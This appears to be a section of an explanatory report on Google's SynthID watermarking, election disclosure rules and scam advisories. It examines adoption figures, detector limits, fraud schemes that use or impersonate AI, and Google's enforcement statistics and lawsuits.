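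The researchers also considered "reversal" attacks, which make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. SynthID seems open to a simple version of this, because Google's detector reports a mark on files that AI has edited as well as those it has generated. Someone could lightly retouch a genuine photo with an AI tool, then present the mark as proof that the photo is fake.

### Adoption and reliability in 2026

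Use of SynthID has grown quickly. In November 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) reported over 20 billion marked items. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported 180 billion items by October. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May and for audio in July. Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use it, and Google's detector will cover Apple's models "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

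In early October 2026 Google opened that detector to anyone who signs in. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, not Richardson, announced the change in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). Rijo (2026) stressed in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a clean result does not show that a file is real. The file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. Google also concedes that the detector can, very rarely, find a mark that isn't there. People make about 1 million verification requests a day across Google's products. At the 0.1% false alarm rate from the laboratory tests, a million unmarked files would produce 1,000 false alarms, but Google has not published a rate for the public tool.

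The system works less well once someone posts a marked file. The publication Indicator tested this in an October 2025 audit that opened with a quotation from Richardson's C2PA post. It put 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and the results were still inconsistent.

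Part of the problem is that companies write the information in different places. IPTC, which maintains a metadata standard for photos, noted that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they weren't reading the field Meta uses. For a report carried by the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record, on eight platforms. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube showed any sign of the video's origin.

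YouTube did better than the others in that test, but it missed the label Meta had attached to its images. That is awkward for Richardson's argument, because Google owns YouTube and she wrote in 2024 that provenance depends on cooperation across the industry.

Law may push companies further than voluntary standards have. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark their output (Mantzarlis, 2025, *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*). OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU in October 2026 to comply.

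### Elections

Google's disclosure rules for election ads and YouTube videos rely more on people declaring what they have made. The advertising rule took effect in mid-November 2023. It required verified election advertisers to put a clear notice where users would probably see it, according to the policy text quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. Google exempted changes that did not affect the ad's claims, which presumably included brightening a photo. YouTube creators make the declaration when they upload.

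Both rules work best on people who intend to obey them, and a campaign that fakes a rival's speech has good reason not to declare it. Watermarks and C2PA records could expose some undeclared fakes, and Richardson's plan to use C2PA data in ad enforcement is a step towards this. But someone who wants to deceive voters can choose a tool that adds neither.

In a post on 19 December 2023, Jasper set out Google's plans for the 2024 elections. In February 2024, Google joined other technology companies in a voluntary accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Senator Mark Warner later asked Google what it was doing about AI-made content, including whether it labelled content that others had generated. In its reply, Google referred him to its published plans for elections in the United States, the European Union, India and the United Kingdom.

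None of these election commitments is in Richardson's own words. She doesn't mention elections in the published part of the keynote or in the C2PA post, although both appeared within two months of the US presidential vote. Jasper's post came before the first document Richardson signed as head of Trust and Safety, so it is unclear whether Jasper worked for her at the time.

The election specialists in Kelley and colleagues' workshops were not generally optimistic about fully automating the moderation of political falsehoods, but they had some hope for provenance. Disclosure rules don't prevent a politician caught on genuine video from calling it a fake, as politicians can now do. Provenance could help, because a signed record from the camera would make that claim harder to get away with, if the platform kept the record.

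By 2026 the 2024 accord had served its purpose. YouTube's disclosure rule still applies, but the wording above on political ads dates from 2023, and that rule may have changed before the US midterms of November 2026.

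## The scams advisories: how criminals use AI and what Google does about it

Richardson has described fraud more concretely than any other kind of misuse. Her account is in Google's scams advisories, which also include advice for the public and cover the policies and products meant to stop each scheme.

Google has published four fraud and scams advisories. Richardson signed the first, *A new way we're helping others track frauds and scams online*, on 14 November 2024, and the third, *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, on 6 November 2025. Karen Courington, a vice president in Trust and Safety, signed the second, published in May 2025 under the same title as the third (Courington, 2025). The fourth, from June 2026, also has that title. It is not clear who signed it, so its contents are best attributed to the company.

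### AI as the tool and AI as the bait

A deepfake is a realistic fake video, image or recording of a person, made with AI. In the first advisory, Richardson described criminals using deepfakes of public figures to promote high-return investments (some in cryptocurrency), giveaways and harmful apps, often on several platforms at once. Scams like these predate AI, which lets criminals fake a famous person's endorsement at little cost.

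She also wrote that AI lets scammers respond quickly to breaking news. Her examples were fake disaster charities and products sold around the April 2024 solar eclipse with false claims of a link to NASA. A fake charity has to make its appeal while people still want to give, and a language model can write the appeal in minutes. She did not say which of these scams had involved AI, and all of them are possible without it.

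The clearest use of AI as a tool in the 2025 advisory is in fraud-recovery scams. Criminals contact people who have already lost money, sometimes using lists of earlier victims, and pose as lawyers, government agencies or blockchain investigators. They promise to recover the money for an upfront fee, and sometimes use generative AI to produce realistic documents.

Richardson also described criminals who use AI as bait, offering "free" or "exclusive" access to popular AI services through fake apps, websites and browser extensions. Some of these steal passwords or install other malicious software, and others charge exorbitant fees. The criminals don't need to use AI themselves to run these scams. In one case from February 2026, however, scammers used AI as both bait and tool. *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”* (Dasic, 2026) described a chatbot that posed as Google's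 Gemini and promised sevenfold returns on a non-existent currency.

Many of the other schemes need no AI. Extortionists flood a business with one-star reviews and demand money to stop. Other scammers text people about unpaid road tolls, and Courington reported that some of these texts were about states that have no toll roads. A deepfake detector would not help against either scheme, or against most fake AI apps.

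Impersonation was also prominent in earlier Google research. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes a study of nearly 200 media reports of misuse published between January 2023 and March 2024. Impersonation was the most frequent tactic, at over 20%, and most cases involved easily available tools, often used without advanced skills. In one case, a company reportedly lost HK$200 million (about US$26 million) after an employee attended an online meeting in which every other participant was a computer-generated imposter. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its sample was skewed because journalists tend to report sensational cases. Marchal and Xu also noted anecdotal evidence that older ways of manipulating content were still more common.

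### How the advisories changed

Criminals' use of AI became less prominent over the four advisories. In November 2024 it featured in three of the five schemes, counting the cryptocurrency frauds that used "hyper-realistic impersonation". In May 2025 Courington mentioned AI only as part of Google's defences. Six months later Richardson wrote that scammers were "increasingly misusing AI tools", but AI featured in only two of the six schemes she described, and in one of those scammers used people's interest in AI to lure them.

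The June 2026 advisory lists fake token giveaways, fraudulent mining software, and tutorials whose code drains the user's crypto wallet under the heading "AI cryptocurrency investments". Google did not explain how these schemes involve AI. More of the advisory is about phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their login details. In the newer form of phishing, a fake login page also captures the session cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in, so the attacker can get past a second security check.

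None of this shows that criminals are using less AI. Google chooses a few trends for each advisory and does not count cases, so a method might disappear from the list because it has become routine.

The statistics in the advisories cover scams of every kind, so they don't settle the matter either. Richardson cited a 2025 survey of 46,000 people by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year and 23% reported that money had been stolen. Her wording doesn't make clear whether the 23% refers to all adults or only to those who had experienced a scam. If the latter, about 13% of all adults lost money.

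In June 2026 Google cited a Nasdaq estimate of nearly $580 billion in global fraud losses for 2025. Courington had earlier cited a Global Anti-Scam Alliance figure of $1 trillion over 12 months. The two figures come from different organisations, so the lower one is not evidence that losses fell.

The FBI, which has tried to count AI-related scams separately, received more than 22,000 complaints about them in 2025, with losses above $893 million, according to an Associated Press story carried in AM 920 The Answer's *AI is a gold mine for spammers and scammers*. Google's June advisory put American losses to cryptocurrency scams that year at more than $11 billion, about twelve times as much, though the two categories overlap. The FBI's figure is probably too low, since victims of a good deepfake may never learn that AI was used.

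### One scam from advertisement to payment

Google's 2024 policy white paper *Tackling scams and fraud together* divides a scam into a hook, an interaction that builds trust, and a closure in which the victim pays. The following example is invented, but the defences in it are Google's.

Suppose a gang makes a video of a well-known businesswoman recommending a trading platform. To run it as a Google ad, the gang needs an advertising account. Google looks for warning signs when someone opens one, such as illegitimate payment details, and has a programme to verify advertisers' identities. By late 2024 it also required financial advertisers in 17 countries and regions to show that the authorities had approved them. In areas prone to abuse, new advertisers must first go through a "get to know you" period. A gang might get around these checks by taking over an established advertiser's account.

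Google then reviews the ad itself. According to *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, Google's models consider the account's age and behaviour and the pattern of the campaign, as well as the ad's content. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most Responsive Search Ads instantly on submission. These are text ads, so instant review would not have covered the gang's video, but Google planned to extend it to other formats in 2026.

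The gang may also use cloaking, showing Google's systems a harmless web page while sending real users to the scam. This can defeat a review of the page, but the fake video is still there for Google to detect.

If the ad runs, a viewer can open a menu beside it to report it or check who the advertiser is. A viewer who clicks the ad lands on the fake trading site. Chrome may then show a warning, particularly if the user has turned on Enhanced Protection mode, which uses AI to assess sites in real time. Google says the mode makes users ten times safer (Li, 2026, *Google says Chrome's Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer*).

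The victim leaves a phone number, and a friendly "adviser" gets in touch. Google's Android apps for calls and messages can warn about suspicious conversations. In October 2026, Google expanded its protections for messages, links, calls and screen sharing (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). The adviser can avoid the message warnings by moving the conversation to another company's app.

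Next, the adviser asks the victim to install a trading app from outside the official store. Google Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, can block some of these apps. In the first six months of a trial in Singapore, it stopped nearly 900,000 attempts to install high-risk apps on more than 200,000 devices.

Finally, the victim sends the money. If it goes by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, Google probably has no part in the transaction, and only the bank or exchange might still stop it. A few months later, someone may call offering to recover the loss.

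Most of these defences work even if nobody has established that the video is a deepfake. That fits what Richardson, then still head of Trust and Safety, said in an October 2026 interview with Ramírez (2026) in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*. She called the work "a game of volume", in which Google tries to recognise patterns of behaviour and the people behind them. Part of the job is to find signals that are useful across products, so evidence against a gang in Gmail could help Google catch the gang's ads.

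### The advice to look at faces

In 2024 Richardson advised people to watch for "unnatural expressions" or strange promotions, because faces in deepfakes often looked unnatural. The advice about promotions is now more useful than the advice about faces. Odd expressions may still reveal a fake, but a video without them isn't necessarily real, and people who rely on this test may trust a good fake more than they otherwise would.

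In early 2024, before Richardson gave the tip, the employee in the HK$200 million case was fooled by a meeting made up entirely of deepfakes. In May 2026, Kaganovich and Stone wrote for Google Cloud, in *Why AI-powered cyber fraud is winning*, that people could no longer rely on obvious red flags such as broken syntax or suspicious links, though they were discussing written messages more than faces. One fraud case and one professional opinion don't establish how often people spot deepfakes, but they are reasons not to depend on looking closely.

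Google's advice now relies less on examining faces for signs of fakery. Courington (2026), in *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, told people on 2 December to be wary when a celebrity in an ad creates false urgency, asks for upfront payment or promises a huge payout. She suggested checking the person's verified social media profiles or the company's main website, which works even if the fake is perfect.

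Richardson gave similar advice in a 2024 conversation with AARP, an American organisation for older people. She told them to slow down, check details such as spelling, and never send money or personal information on the spot. Checking spelling is less useful now that scammers can use language models to write their messages.

### What Google's enforcement figures show

Google's main rule against deepfake endorsements in ads is part of its Misrepresentation policy. *Update to Misrepresentation policy (March 2024)* (2024) extended the policy to ads that get people to part with money or information by impersonating a public figure, brand or organisation, or by falsely implying endorsement by one. Google suspends violators immediately, without warning, and permanently bans them from advertising with it. The rule doesn't mention AI, so Google can apply it without proving how someone made the ad.

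Rodriguez (2025) wrote in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* that a team of more than 100 experts had worked on countermeasures, including this change. Google permanently suspended over 700,000 advertiser accounts, and reports of this kind of scam ad fell by 90%. Such a large drop probably reflects some real improvement, but people only report fakes they recognise, so better deepfakes would also reduce reports. Rodriguez did not give the totals behind the percentage.

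More recent figures on impersonation are vaguer. Courington wrote in December 2026 that Google had suspended "hundreds of thousands" of accounts for impersonation since 2024. The 700,000 suspended in the first year already fit that description, so readers cannot tell how many came later.

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* has no separate count for impersonation. It lists 421.5 million ads blocked or removed for misrepresentation of all kinds, about twice the 206 million that Google reported for 2023. The increase could reflect more scams or better detection, and the broader rule may account for some of it. Google also removed 602 million ads that broke the policies most closely associated with scams and suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity.

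A Google spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company does not report how many of these ads used AI because it enforces its rules according to what an ad does, not how it was made. The spokesperson added that many AI-generated ads come from legitimate businesses. Google's approach to enforcement is sensible, but it means that no one can tell from Google's figures whether AI is making ad fraud worse.

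Google's most prominent claim is that, of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed in 2025, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. The rest could number up to 83 million. More importantly, the percentage covers only ads that Google eventually caught, so it doesn't measure what share of all scam ads Google catches.

PPC Land reported that total account suspensions fell from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025. Google attributes the decline to more precise enforcement with Gemini and says incorrect suspensions fell by 80%. It did not say how many suspensions had been incorrect, so outsiders cannot check how much of the decline came from fewer mistakes.

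### Scam ads that still get through

In September 2026 the security company Netskope described a scam campaign that had used Google Ads on at least 284 legitimate websites. According to Novaknown's *Scammers Used Google Ads on at Least 284 Sites* (2026), clicking an ad opened a fake security warning that made the user's computer look locked and urged them to call a support number. Netskope saw clicks at 619 of its customer organisations between 31 August and 14 September, a count that does not measure how many people called or paid. The websites had not been hacked, so the scam reached them through Google's advertising system.

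Richardson had described nearly the same scheme in November 2024, when she warned that after people clicked on ads, scammers were redirecting them to pages with false messages that their computers were infected or blocked. Google had already announced restrictions on ads for third-party technical support in 2018. The scheme does not require AI, and it still worked almost two years after her warning.

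Google generally responds that it stops nearly all bad ads before they run and can act quickly on the rest. It says Gemini helped it act on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. Help Net Security's *Google wipes out 602 million scam ads with Gemini on duty* attributes the ads that get through to the volume Google handles. That is a fair explanation, but even a quick response to reports comes too late to protect the first people who click.

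### Lawsuits and policy proposals

Google also takes scammers to court. In its June 2026 advisory, it mentioned successful legal action against Lighthouse, a phishing kit, but gave no details of the case. Phishing kits are ready-made tools that let criminals copy a brand's website almost instantly, so shutting one down can disrupt many gangs.

That same month, Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime network, accusing it of using Gemini in a scam operation reported to be "massive" (Dent, 2026, *Google sues Chinese scammers using Gemini AI for fraud*). The group allegedly used Gemini to help build its spam messages (Claims Journal, 2026, *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says*). Google's four advisories mention Gemini as a defence but never as a tool that criminals have misused.

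On the day of the first advisory, Google also published policy proposals, signed by its head of government affairs rather than Richardson. In *A safer internet*, Erickson (2024) asked governments to pay for public education and to make it easier for technology companies, banks and police to share information across borders. He also asked for "good samaritan" protections, which would limit companies' legal risk when they act against scams in good faith.

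Sharing information could help with the payment stage, where Google can do least. The legal protections might encourage companies to block suspicious accounts sooner, but they would also benefit Google directly. Erickson did not propose that platforms compensate people who lose money through scam ads. Having to compensate them would give Google a stronger financial reason to catch those ads.

In March 2026 Google joined Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and other companies in an industry accord against online scams (Courington, 2026, *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*). The companies agreed to share intelligence about threats and coordinate their defences, which might make it harder for a gang banned by one company to start again on another's platform.
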